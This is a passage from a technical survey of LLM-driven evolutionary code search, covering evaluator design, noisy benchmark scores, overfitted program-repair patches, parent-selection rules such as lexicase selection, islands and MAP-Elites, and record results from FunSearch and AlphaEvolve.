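More detailed feedback can make the search less effective. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of detail on a cloud-computing problem, where a program must finish a job by a deadline while making as much use as possible of cheap machines that can become unavailable at any time. When the feedback gave only the total cost, the search cut costs by 7.7 per cent. Adding the five worst scenarios raised the saving to 13.0 per cent, but a full breakdown of every scenario reduced it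 to 10.2 per cent. Cheng and colleagues think the extra detail led programs to fit the test scenarios too closely. The comparison covered one problem, so the best level of detail may differ for others.

### What a score can establish

Evaluators differ a good deal in what a high score proves.

| Evaluator | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | This object meets the stated conditions | Whether a better object exists |
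| Test suite | The program is right on the tested inputs | What it does on other inputs |
| Simulator | The program works well in the simulation | Whether it works in the real system |
| Runtime measurement | The program ran this fast on this machine and data | Its speed elsewhere, and whether its output is correct |
| Benchmark score | An agent solved this share of a sample of tasks | Its true success rate, and its ability at other work |
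| Model judge | A particular model rated the output highly | Whether the rating is right |
| Formal proof | The stated theorem is true | Whether the theorem says what the user meant |

Exact checks work best when the search is looking for a single object. A method for multiplying matrices, for example, can be written as a set of numbers that either reproduces the product exactly or doesn't. AlphaEvolve's programs search for these numbers with approximate arithmetic, so Novikov and colleagues had the evaluator round every number to the nearest whole or half. A nearly correct method then either becomes exactly correct or fails. But the check can't show that a method is the best possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 3×3 matrices, which takes 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether fewer would be enough.

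A program that has to handle new inputs is harder to check. The first worked example tested programs for x² + x at −1, 0, 1 and 2. The formula x² + x + (x+1)·x·(x−1)·(x−2) passes all four tests because the added product is zero at each of those points, but at x = 3 it gives 36 instead of 12. A test at 3 would rule out this formula, but a slightly longer one would pass that test too and still be wrong at other inputs.

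A formal proof can cover every input. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes searches that maximise a score from searches for a certificate, such as a proof, that a verifier accepts. Acceptance by a reliable verifier is very strong evidence, but only for the theorem as written. If the theorem states that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, much like the packing evaluator's check for lost items. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* mentions that an expert can certify a mathematical result when a computer can't confirm that it is correct, but no expert could do that for thousands of candidates.

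Cheng and colleagues relied mostly on simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. Their simulator for scheduling database transactions treats every operation as taking one unit of time. A schedule that does well under this assumption may do worse on a real database, where some operations take much longer than others. They add that the accuracy a simulator needs depends partly on which solutions the search explores. A simulator that is accurate enough for familiar algorithms may therefore be too inaccurate for an unfamiliar one.

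Other work on the same machine can slow a program down, so a single timing may be inaccurate. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends warm-up runs and taking the best of several timings. Taking the best is reasonable for repeated timings of one program, since interference usually makes a program look slower than it is. The correctness tests must come first, because a program that does nothing would otherwise score well on speed.

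Language models can grade qualities that are hard to write into a formula. Novikov and colleagues, for instance, let a separate model score programs for simplicity or discard those that fail some criterion. Google Cloud, however, later warned against steering a search with a model's raw ratings, which it considers slow, noisy and easy to exploit. For matters of taste, it suggests having an expert choose between pairs of outputs and fitting a statistical model to those choices. The resulting formula always gives the same output the same score, but it only imitates the expert and may go wrong on outputs unlike any the expert compared.

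*CVEvolve* (2026) automates even the writing of the evaluator. Users who need algorithms for processing scientific data describe their metric in ordinary language, and the agent turns the description into code. This helps scientists who have data but no evaluator. But if the agent misreads the description, the search will optimize the wrong thing, so someone who understands the metric should read the code before the search begins.

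### Partial credit

Early in a search, most programs are bad, and selection needs to know which are less bad. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a game-playing program judged by the number of matches it wins. If every early candidate loses every match, they all tie. Points scored within matches can separate them:

score = matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible)

The weight w must be below 1 so that no number of points can make up for a lost match. An extra win adds 1 to the score, and the fraction of points can't exceed 1, so points always add less than a win. With w = 3, the search would favour a program with six wins and 90 per cent of the points, which would score 8.7, over a program with seven wins and 30 per cent of the points, which would score 7.9.

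AlphaEvolve's matrix problem had a similar difficulty. Many programs tie because the number of multiplications is always a whole number. Novikov and colleagues ran each program from several random starting points and also recorded how often it reached its best result. Among tied programs, one that reaches its best result from half its starting points ranks above one that does so from a tenth.

A fitness score can give incorrect programs partial credit and still rank them below correct ones. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because it is closer to working than a program that passes none. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends treating correctness as a hard gate, so that no incorrect program can get a good score by being fast. A large penalty for each failed test can achieve both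 aims. If the score is the percentage gain in speed minus 100,000 for every failed test, a program that fails one test ranks above a program that fails four, but no realistic gain in speed will raise it above a correct program.

Some broken programs are worth repairing. When Cheng and colleagues had their system retry failed candidates, it turned one program that had run past a 600-second limit into a version that took 2.6 seconds and was the best program of the run.

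### Several objectives at once

Users often want a program that is both accurate and fast. The simplest approach is to add the scores together with weights. In one of Cheng and colleagues' problems, a program rearranges a table so that a language model reading the rows can reuse as much of its earlier work as possible. The score was

0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 × 1/(1 + runtime),

where the hit rate measures how much the model can reuse. If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from 4 to 1 adds 0.015 to the score, which is worth as much as a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the hit rate. The user has to decide on this exchange rate before seeing what programs are possible. Cheng and colleagues admit that they struggled with such a choice on another problem, where they had to weigh an even distribution of work against speed.

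The alternative is to keep the scores separate. One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The programs that no other program dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Suppose program A answers 95 per cent of questions correctly in 120 milliseconds, B answers 92 per cent in 60 milliseconds, and C answers 90 per cent in 80 milliseconds. B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the search can keep both and leave the choice to the user.

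Selecting programs on the Pareto frontier stops being useful when there are too many scores. With ten unrelated scores, a randomly chosen program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten. In a population of 100 such programs, more than 90 would be on the frontier on average, leaving little basis for choosing among them. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores.

Novikov and colleagues found that adding extra scores often improved results on the main score, even when that was the only one the user cared about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel in different ways also tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples to build on.

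### Dropping weak candidates early

Good tests can be slow. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the evaluator as a frequent bottleneck in AlphaEvolve, where a single program may have 1,000 seconds to run. AlphaEvolve therefore lets users arrange their tests in a *cascade*. A quick first run weeds out broken programs. The remaining programs go through increasingly difficult tests, reaching each stage only if their earlier results were good enough.

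The savings can be large. Here is an invented example with 1,000 candidates, where a fifth pass the first stage and a tenth of those pass the second:

| Stage | Time per candidate | Candidates tested | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 10 seconds | 1,000 | 3 hours |
| Medium tests | 10 minutes | 200 | 33 hours |
| Full tests | 5 hours | 20 | 100 hours |

The cascade takes about 136 hours, while running the full tests on every candidate would take 5,000. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait further but doesn't reduce the computation. If a 100-hour evaluation divides evenly among 600 machines, it finishes in ten minutes, roughly the longest that Google Cloud recommends for one evaluation.

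A test that uses little computing time can reject a good program. A neural network that learns slowly at first but ends up better than its rivals may fail a short training trial. If two early stages each pass 90 per cent of the best programs, and their errors are independent, 19 per cent of the best programs never reach the full tests.

Noisy scores make quick preliminary tests less reliable. GEPA runs the full tests on a proposal only if it first improves on its parent in a small batch. On a network-traffic problem where the same program could score differently from run to run, GEPA rejected 89 to 97 per cent of proposals. Cheng and colleagues blame the noisy comparisons, although many of the rejected proposals may have been poor anyway. They recommend evaluating each candidate several times and using the median score, which uses up some of the time saved by the preliminary tests.

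### The best of many noisy scores

Benchmark scores are noisy in a way that matters especially for evolving agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and tests its new versions in stages. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40 per cent, and researchers test it on 50 tasks. If it has the same chance on every task and the results are independent, the standard error of its score is

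√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. Scores anywhere from 33 to 47 per cent would be unremarkable.

Now suppose a search produces 80 agents, all with a true rate of 40 per cent. The highest of 80 independent values from a normal distribution lies about 2.43 standard errors above the mean on average, so the best agent will appear to score about

40 + 2.43 × 6.9 ≈ 57 per cent.

An exact calculation using whole tasks gives the same answer, 28.5 successes out of 50. A single agent would solve 29 or more tasks less than 1 per cent of the time, but the search tested 80 agents. With 1,000 agents, the apparent best score rises to about 63 per cent without any real improvement. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests using from about 100 programs to thousands, so searches of this size are realistic.

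The calculation assumes that results are independent across tasks and across agents, which is not true of real benchmarks. Suppose the 80 agents all face the same 50 tasks, and each agent solves half of the tasks 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other half. The true rate is still 40 per cent, but the standard error drops to 4 points and the best agent scores about 48 per cent. Agents that share a *lineage*, the chain of parents leading back to the starting program, also share code, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This usually reduces the gap between the best agent and the rest. But if the chosen tasks happen to suit all the related agents, every score will be too high, and comparing the agents won't reveal the error.

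The remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score falls back to 40 per cent. The new score is also noisy, with a standard error of 6.9 points again on 50 fresh tasks and 2.2 on 500. Running the original tasks again is less informative, because an agent that happens to suit those tasks will do well on them every time.

The fresh tasks must also not be used for selection, which makes them a *held-out test*. If the researchers retest ten of the agents on 50 new tasks and report the highest score, which will be about 51 per cent, they have made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

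In a real search, some agents are better than others. Suppose their true success rates follow a normal distribution around 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance from ability is then 25 and the variance from noise is about 48, so about a third (25/73) of an agent's lead over the average is likely to be real. An agent that scored 57 per cent is probably better than average, but by about 6 points instead of 17, so its expected score on fresh tasks is about 46 per cent.

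### Patches that pass the tests

Even a noise-free test can mislead, because a program may do well on the tests used in the search but worse on other cases of the same task. This is called *overfitting*, and in evolved code it is best studied in automated program repair.

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the repair method that became GenProg. A user supplies a C program, at least one test that triggers the bug, and other tests for behaviour that the program must keep. GenProg represents the program as a syntax tree and edits it by deleting whole statements, swapping them or inserting copies from elsewhere in the same program. It concentrates on the statements that the failing test runs. The search ends when a version passes all the tests. GenProg then removes every change that the repair doesn't need, as Le Goues, Nguyen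 and colleagues explain in *GenProg*.

One early success involved a bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music player on the last day of a leap year. The clock code subtracted the days of one year at a time, and on day 366 it kept looping without subtracting anything. *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*, by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, uses this bug to illustrate the method. A test with that date exposes the bug, and tests with ordinary dates check that the clock still works.

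A larger trial covered 105 bugs in eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. GenProg repaired 55 of them at an average cost of $7.32 each, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). That average includes the cost of failed runs, since the attempts on all 105 bugs cost $403 in total.

Patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, looked much worse than reported when Qi, Long and colleagues examined them in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Most of the reported patches did not produce correct outputs even on the tests they had supposedly passed, because the code that evaluated them contained errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. Removing a feature that crashes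 stops the crash, so the patch looks successful unless another test uses that feature. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives the overfitting rates from this study as 92 to 98 per cent.

Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the three systems, which suggests that their more elaborate searches added little.

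Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, addressed the problem of using the same tests to repair a program and to judge the repair. They used student programs with two independent test suites, so that one could guide the repair and the other could check it. They found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted their repairs to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices. The tests are therefore partly to blame, because they allow wrong repairs whether a tool or a person writes the repair.

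An obvious solution is to use more tests. However, *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*, by Fast, Le Goues and colleagues, points out that many programs have hundreds of tests and that running them all on every candidate takes a lot of computation. Someone also has to know the correct result for each test. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added automatically generated tests for 224 Java bugs. The extra tests changed which patches the tools produced but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

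A follow-up, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), helps explain this by separating two kinds of failure. An incomplete fix leaves part of the bug in place, while a regression breaks something that used to work. The generated tests were effective against regressions, which makes sense because a test generator can create new inputs but usually has to take the expected outputs from the existing program. Those outputs are correct except where the bug affects them.

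Other researchers tried to filter out bad patches after the search had found them. *Astor* (2018) reviews two such attempts. Opad ran patched programs on large numbers of generated inputs and rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75 per cent). The other compared how patches and tests behaved, and blocked 56 per cent of incorrect patches without blocking any correct ones. Both are useful, but they missed about 25 and 44 per cent of the bad patches, respectively.

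These studies were done before language models wrote most automated patches. A model trained on millions of human repairs may delete features less often, so the old error rates probably don't apply to it directly. But a model's wrong patches will pass a weak test suite just as GenProg's did, and the newer systems do overfit. When Cheng and colleagues evolved schedulers against a single pattern of machine availability, the schedulers did worse on workloads they had not seen, and using more varied patterns reduced the problem. Cheng and colleagues also recommend a separate validation set and a penalty on program length, which discourages programs from storing answers to particular tests. EvoTrace, a more recent study, compares public scores with private ones to check for overfitting.

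## Choosing parents and keeping the population diverse

Once the evaluator has scored the candidates, the search picks parents. *Selection pressure* is how strongly this choice favors better programs. If the pressure is too low, the search uses most of its computation changing poor programs. If it is too high, one program that did well early supplies most of the parents, and the population soon consists of its near-copies. Near-copies tend to have the same faults, so combining them achieves little, and the search stalls even if a different kind of program would have led to better results.

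### Setting the pressure

The most direct rule is *fitness-proportional selection*, which picks program i with probability

p(i) = f(i) / Σ f(j),

where f is a positive fitness score and the sum runs over the whole population. The trouble is that the pressure depends on the scale of the scores. If two programs score 2 and 1, the better one becomes the parent two-thirds of the time. If they score 102 and 101, its share drops to 50.2 per cent, although the gap is the same. This happens naturally late in a run, when most programs are decent. A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A good but unremarkable program scores 2.541 and the best known ones about 2.636, and a proportional choice between the two picks the better one only 50.9 per cent of the time.

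*Tournament selection* uses only the order of the scores. The computer draws k programs at random, and the best of them becomes the parent. In a population of N programs with no ties, where the same program can be drawn twice, the program of rank r (1 is the best) becomes the parent with probability

p(r) = [(N − r + 1)^k − (N − r)^k] / N^k.

The first term counts the draws in which no individual ranks above r, and the second subtracts those in which every individual ranks below it. The tournament size k sets the selection pressure, and the table shows its effect in a population of 100. The last column assumes that children are exact copies of their parents and ignores chance.

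| Tournament size | Best program's share of parents | Bottom half's share of parents | Copies of the best program after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 47% |
| 7 | 7% | 0.8% | 97% |

Even a tournament size of seven gives the best program only 7 per cent of the parents at first, but its copies also win tournaments, so its share compounds over the generations.

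Some evolutionary coding agents also choose parents by rank. *CodeEvolve* makes a program's chance of being chosen proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses the more general r^−α, where a larger α favours high-ranked programs more strongly. In a population of 100, the best program is chosen 1 per cent of the time when α is 0, 19 per cent when it is 1 and 61 per cent when it is 2. A very large α gives *hill climbing*, which always builds on the current best program.

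ShinkaEvolve's other rule, which resembles the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, also counts how often the search has already used a program as a parent. It weights each program by the product of two factors. The first is between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score relative to the median, and the second is 1/(1 + number of children). A median program with no children has a weight of 0.5, while an outstanding program with nine children has a weight of at most 0.1, so the search is at least five times as likely to choose the median program.

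The right amount of selection pressure can change during a run. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve fails to converge on the circle problem unless someone stops it after 100 iterations and restarts it with settings for refinement.

The number of children that improve on their parents is a poor guide for setting selection pressure. In CodeEvolve's runs with 32 circles, refinement improved 74 per cent of parents from the weakest quarter of the population but only 13 per cent from the strongest quarter. A search that concentrates on weak parents will therefore produce plenty of improvements, but many of the improved programs will still be poor.

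### Selecting on one test at a time

*Lexicase selection* compares programs one test at a time, whereas all the rules above first reduce a program's results to a single number. *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2014) describes the procedure. To choose a parent, the computer puts the tests in random order and keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first test. Among those, it keeps the ones with the lowest error on the second, and so on until one program is left. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random. It shuffles the tests again for the next parent.

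The three programs from the x² + x example have the same total error, but lexicase selection can distinguish between them because their errors fall on different inputs.

| First input | Programs left | What decides between them | `x*x` | `x+x` | `x+1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | `x+1` | Only one is left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | `x*x`, `x+x` | −1 favours `x*x`, 1 favours `x+x` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | `x+x`, `x+1` | −1 favours `x+1`, 0 and 2 favour `x+x` | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
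| 2 | `x*x`, `x+x` | −1 favours `x*x`, 1 favours `x+x` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

Each input is equally likely to come first, so the last row gives the chances of selection. These chances don't help the search here, because the solution needs a multiplication and lexicase selection is least likely to pick `x*x`, the only program that has one.

The advantage of lexicase selection appears when a mediocre program joins the population. Suppose a fourth program is off by 0.9 at every input. Its total error of 3.6 is the lowest, so it wins every tournament it enters, and with a tournament size of seven it supplies 87 per cent of the parents. Lexicase selection picks it only when input 2 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time, and still picks `x+1` a third of the time because `x+1` is exactly right at −1. Programs like `x+1`, which do very well on some tests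 and badly on others, are called *specialists*. They may contain a working solution to part of the problem that a total score can hide.

*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) found that, in real runs, lexicase selection rarely used more than half of the tests to choose a parent, and often used less than a quarter. It picked specialists much more often than tournament selection did, and the programs it picked usually ranked no better on total error.

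Helmuth and colleagues compared lexicase selection with tournaments of several sizes on four problems: finding certain terms in finite algebras, designing digital multipliers, counting the words in a file and finding a formula for the factorial function. They also compared it with *implicit fitness sharing*, which divides the reward for each test among the programs that solve it, so a test that only one program solves is worth more. In the x² + x example, implicit fitness sharing would give `x*x`, `x+x` and `x+1` scores of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They report that lexicase selection made the search much better at finding solutions and kept the population more diverse. All four problems are "uncompromising", meaning that a solution must do as well as possible on every test. The case for lexicase selection is weaker when a good solution has to give up some performance on one test to gain on another,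 as with a wind turbine that must work in both light and strong winds.

The comparison doesn't show that specialists cause the improvement. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) tested this by preventing lexicase selection from choosing specialists. Performance and population diversity both fell, which is good evidence that specialists matter.

Lexicase selection can be slow. In the worst case, choosing a full generation of parents takes a number of steps proportional to P²T, where P is the population size and T the number of tests, compared with PT for tournament selection. With 1,000 programs and 100 tests, that is 100 million steps instead of 100,000, although in practice most programs drop out after a few tests.

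Lexicase selection also has a problem when errors can take any value, because exact ties are rare and the first test usually decides which program is selected. A variant called epsilon-lexicase therefore keeps every program whose error is close to the lowest. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed*, compared this variant with tournament selection when both used down-sampling, which scores programs on only a sample of the tests. Earlier work had found that down-sampling significantly improves tournament selection too, and tournaments run faster than lexicase. Geiger and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on improving tournament selection as well as lexicase.

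### Islands

A search can also stay diverse by dividing the population into *islands*, subpopulations that evolve separately. A program that does well on one island can take over that island but not the others. FunSearch uses islands and also groups programs by their test results.

In FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues start every island with a copy of the user's program. To build a prompt, the system picks an island uniformly at random and draws both example programs from it. It then adds the new program to the same island.

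Within an island, FunSearch clusters programs that have identical scores on every test input. It first picks a cluster and then a program inside it, favouring shorter programs. This makes it harder for duplicates to take over. Suppose an island held 50 copies of `x+x` and one copy each of `x*x` and `x+1`. Picking programs at random would choose `x+x` 96 per cent of the time. If FunSearch grouped them by their errors and scored each cluster by its total error, the three clusters would tie and each would have a one-third chance of being picked, however many copies it contained.

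When the clusters have different scores, FunSearch picks cluster i with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T), where T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N).

Here s(i) is the cluster's score, usually an average over the test inputs, n is the number of programs on the island, and T₀ and N are fixed settings. The *temperature* T controls how strongly selection favors high scores. If one cluster scores a point higher than another, FunSearch is 2.7 times as likely to pick it when T is 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when T is 0.1. The temperature falls as the island gains programs and returns to T₀ after every N additions. In each cycle, FunSearch therefore samples widely at first and then concentrates on the island's best clusters.

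Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best programs and wipes the worse half. It restarts each wiped island with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to separate experiments, where unpromising ones end early and promising ones run longer. The resets reduce diversity between islands because they spread the lineages of the successful ones. If a program scores well by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator, the resets can spread it in the same way as a good program.

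CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve copy good programs between islands without wiping any islands. Both hold back each island's best program so that the islands stay different. *CodeEvolve* tested three arrangements on the problem with 32 circles. Islands arranged in a ring, where each exchanged programs only with its two neighbours, produced the best results and were the only ones to beat AlphaEvolve's score. Letting every island exchange programs with every other was only slightly better on average than no exchange, probably because good programs spread too quickly.

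### Worse programs as stepping stones

Suppose a search is used to speed up a program that finds customer records by reading through a long list. A much faster version would first build an index and then use it for every lookup. But adding the code that builds the index makes the program slower until another change makes the lookups use it. A search that keeps only the fastest programs will discard the intermediate version and may never reach the faster one.

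Such a problem is called *deceptive* because following the score leads the search away from the best solution. The fastest version without an index may be a *local optimum*, a program that no small change improves. Islands and moderate selection pressure let worse programs survive a little longer, but an archive can keep them indefinitely.

*Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores the score when choosing parents. As Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user defines a distance between behaviours, such as how far apart two robots end up, and the search rewards programs whose behaviour differs from that of earlier ones. It uses performance only to decide when to stop. On deceptive problems it can do better than a search guided by the score, because a drop in score doesn't prevent it from leaving a local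 optimum. It works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large, because programs can then keep producing new behaviours that are useless.

Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, still scores every design but compares it only with designs that have similar traits. The user chooses a few traits and divides each into ranges, which produces a grid. For a robot whose score is its speed, the traits might be height and weight. Each cell stores the best design found so far with that combination of traits. In the basic version, the search picks a filled cell at random, makes a child by changing a copy of the design there, and measures the child's speed, height and weight. The child takes the cell that matches its traits if that cell is empty or the child is faster than the design stored there. Otherwise the search discards it.

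In the lookup example, a trait could be whether the program builds an index. The slow version with an unused index then competes only with other programs that build one, so it survives until a later change puts the index to use.

Children often land in a different cell from their parents, so progress in one part of the grid can help another. For example, a light robot may be the best starting point for a fast heavy one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than searches dedicated to each cell. They describe their paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all its experiments, so it is a better source for how the method works than for how well it performs.

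*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) mathematically compares MAP-Elites with a simple evolutionary algorithm that looks only for better scores. It studies two families of hard problems, including set cover, where the aim is to cover every item using as few of the given sets as possible. MAP-Elites reaches the best approximation that any fast algorithm can guarantee, in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, while the simple algorithm needs exponential time on some instances. The proof shows that keeping diverse solutions can greatly speed up a search, but it doesn't show how often programming problems resemble those instances.

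### Tests of selection rules in coding agents

Researchers often test the parts of a system by *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one part and running the system again. Lange and colleagues tested parent selection this way on the circle problem, comparing ShinkaEvolve's weighted rule with hill climbing and with a version that always returned to the starting program. Hill climbing made fast progress at first but soon levelled off. Runs with the weighted rule kept improving and ended with the best result, while always returning to the starting program did worst.

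On the problem with 32 circles, *CodeEvolve* compared MAP-Elites with a simple list of the best programs. Only the runs with MAP-Elites beat AlphaEvolve's score. The best variant placed a fixed number of cells throughout the space of traits instead of using a regular grid. *CodeEvolve* also tested what to show the model alongside the parent program. Runs beat AlphaEvolve's score when the model saw two or three other programs from the population, but never when it saw only the parent's ancestors, so access to other lineages seems to help.

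AdaEvolve is an agent that adjusts its selection during the run, and its ablations come with more detailed numbers. Each island tracks G, a running average of the squares of its recent relative improvements. Its probability of exploring is

I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G),

apart from a small constant added to G. When exploring, AdaEvolve picks parents uniformly and asks the model for a different approach. Otherwise it picks parents in proportion to fitness and asks for refinements. It also sends more requests to islands with recent gains. It measures those gains against the best score on any island, so a rise from 1 to 1.5 on a poor island counts for less than a rise from 100 to 110 on a good one. When all the islands stall, AdaEvolve can start a new one and ask a language model to suggest a new strategy, which it calls meta-guidance.

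*AdaEvolve* removed these features one at a time on the 26-circle problem and on a signal-processing task, in which a program smooths a noisy series of measurements. The table gives averages over three runs, and higher is better.

| Version | Circles | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Fixed 30% exploration | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| Islands take equal turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
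| Always two islands | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five islands | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No meta-guidance | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing meta-guidance, which changes the prompt rather than the choice of parents, hurt performance most on both problems. Meta-guidance helped in one run on the circle problem after the score had stalled at 2.541, also OpenEvolve's best score with either of the two language models tested. The guidance added a suggestion to move the circles with a numerical optimiser, and the next program scored 2.610. Selection could have preserved that idea only after the model had produced it.

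The other rows are harder to interpret. The full system's score of 0.718 matches its best run in the main results, where its average is 0.698. Measured against that average, fixing the exploration rate lowers the score by only 0.017, less than the spread between runs. The published formula also hardly changes the exploration rate. Even if every new program beat the island's best by 10 per cent, the probability of exploring would fall only from 70 to 65 per cent. The fixed version explored 30 per cent of the time, so the comparison may be mostly between high and low exploration. The signal-processing run that reached 0.718 never started a new island, so a lack of new islands can't easily explain why scores dropped to 0.551 and 0.609 when the number of islands was fixed.

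An ablation of another system gives clearer evidence that selection matters. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) removed parts of Famou Agent, which evolves programs that predict a vehicle's air resistance. The adaptive rule for sampling programs and the islands contributed the most, again in results averaged over three runs.

Three runs are few for searches that depend so much on luck. In the hardest of FunSearch's cap set problems, only four of 140 experiments found the record set. Three runs of that system would have a 92 per cent chance of all failing, and a researcher doing an ablation might wrongly conclude that some part of it was useless. More runs can be too expensive. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) compared its system, AntEvolve, with versions that lacked score-based selection or islands, but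 the cost limited each version to a single run.

### When an archive is wasted effort

An archive takes little storage. Most of the extra work is evaluating the children of its weaker programs, which is worthwhile only if some weak program can lead to improvements that the best ones can't. If small changes to the best program keep improving it, hill climbing will find good programs sooner.

A short run is another reason to do without a grid. Three traits with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells. If a run produces only 150 programs, most of them may land in cells of their own, where they never compete. Picking filled cells at random then gives the best program as little as a 0.7 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 18 per cent under CodeEvolve's rank rule. Badly chosen traits cause a similar waste, since a grid based on the length of variable names would preserve many programs that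 all work in the same way.

Language models may also make archives less necessary. A model that can write the index and the code that uses it in one change can skip the slow intermediate version. Archives should then matter mostly for steps too large or too unfamiliar for the model to take at once.

On some tasks, the choice of search method makes little difference to the final result. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared several designs, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and versions of CodeEvolve, on one benchmark. The best program from every controlled ablation scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on held-out tests, and every family of designs reached that range. These are each design's best results, so the designs may still have differed in how quickly or reliably they reached them.

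## What evolved programs have achieved, and what evolution contributed

Evolutionary searches with language models have broken records in mathematics and, according to Google, made its data centres more efficient. Most of the mathematical records are easy to check, because they are objects that anyone can download and test. Evolution's contribution to them is harder to determine, because the language model might have found the same things without it, or the people who set up the problem might have done the hard part.

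### Records that anyone can check

FunSearch's best-known result is an eight-dimensional cap set, a set of grid points with no three in a line. The grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set previously known had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. To check it, a computer takes each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set, works out the third point on their line, and confirms that this point isn't in the set. The check is quick and doesn't depend on the program that built the set.

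Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the matched constructions were probably already optimal.

| Problem | Better if | Earlier best | New best | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set in 8 dimensions | Higher | 496 | 512 | FunSearch |
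| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | AlphaEvolve |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.634 | 2.6358 | AlphaEvolve |
| Sums and differences of finite sets | Higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | AlphaEvolve |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | AlphaEvolve |

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. An arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions proves only that the kissing number there is at least 593, and the other constructions also prove a bound in only one direction. The gains range from 3.2 per cent for the cap set to less than a thousandth of 1 per cent for minimum overlap.

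For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for constructions, instead of the constructions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Programs that did well early in a run made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialised in fine-tuning. Several quite different programs therefore often contributed to the final construction.

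Some of the newest records concern Ramsey numbers. R(3,13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know one another or thirteen who are all strangers, and nobody knows its exact value. In 2026 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise its lower bound from 60 to 61, and those of four other Ramsey numbers by one each. The proof that R(3,13) is at least 61 is a network of 60 people that contains neither kind of group. A program can check the network without going through most of the roughly 5 trillion ways to pick 13 people out of 60, because it can drop a group of supposed strangers as soon as two of them know each other.

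### The earlier record for 4×4 matrices

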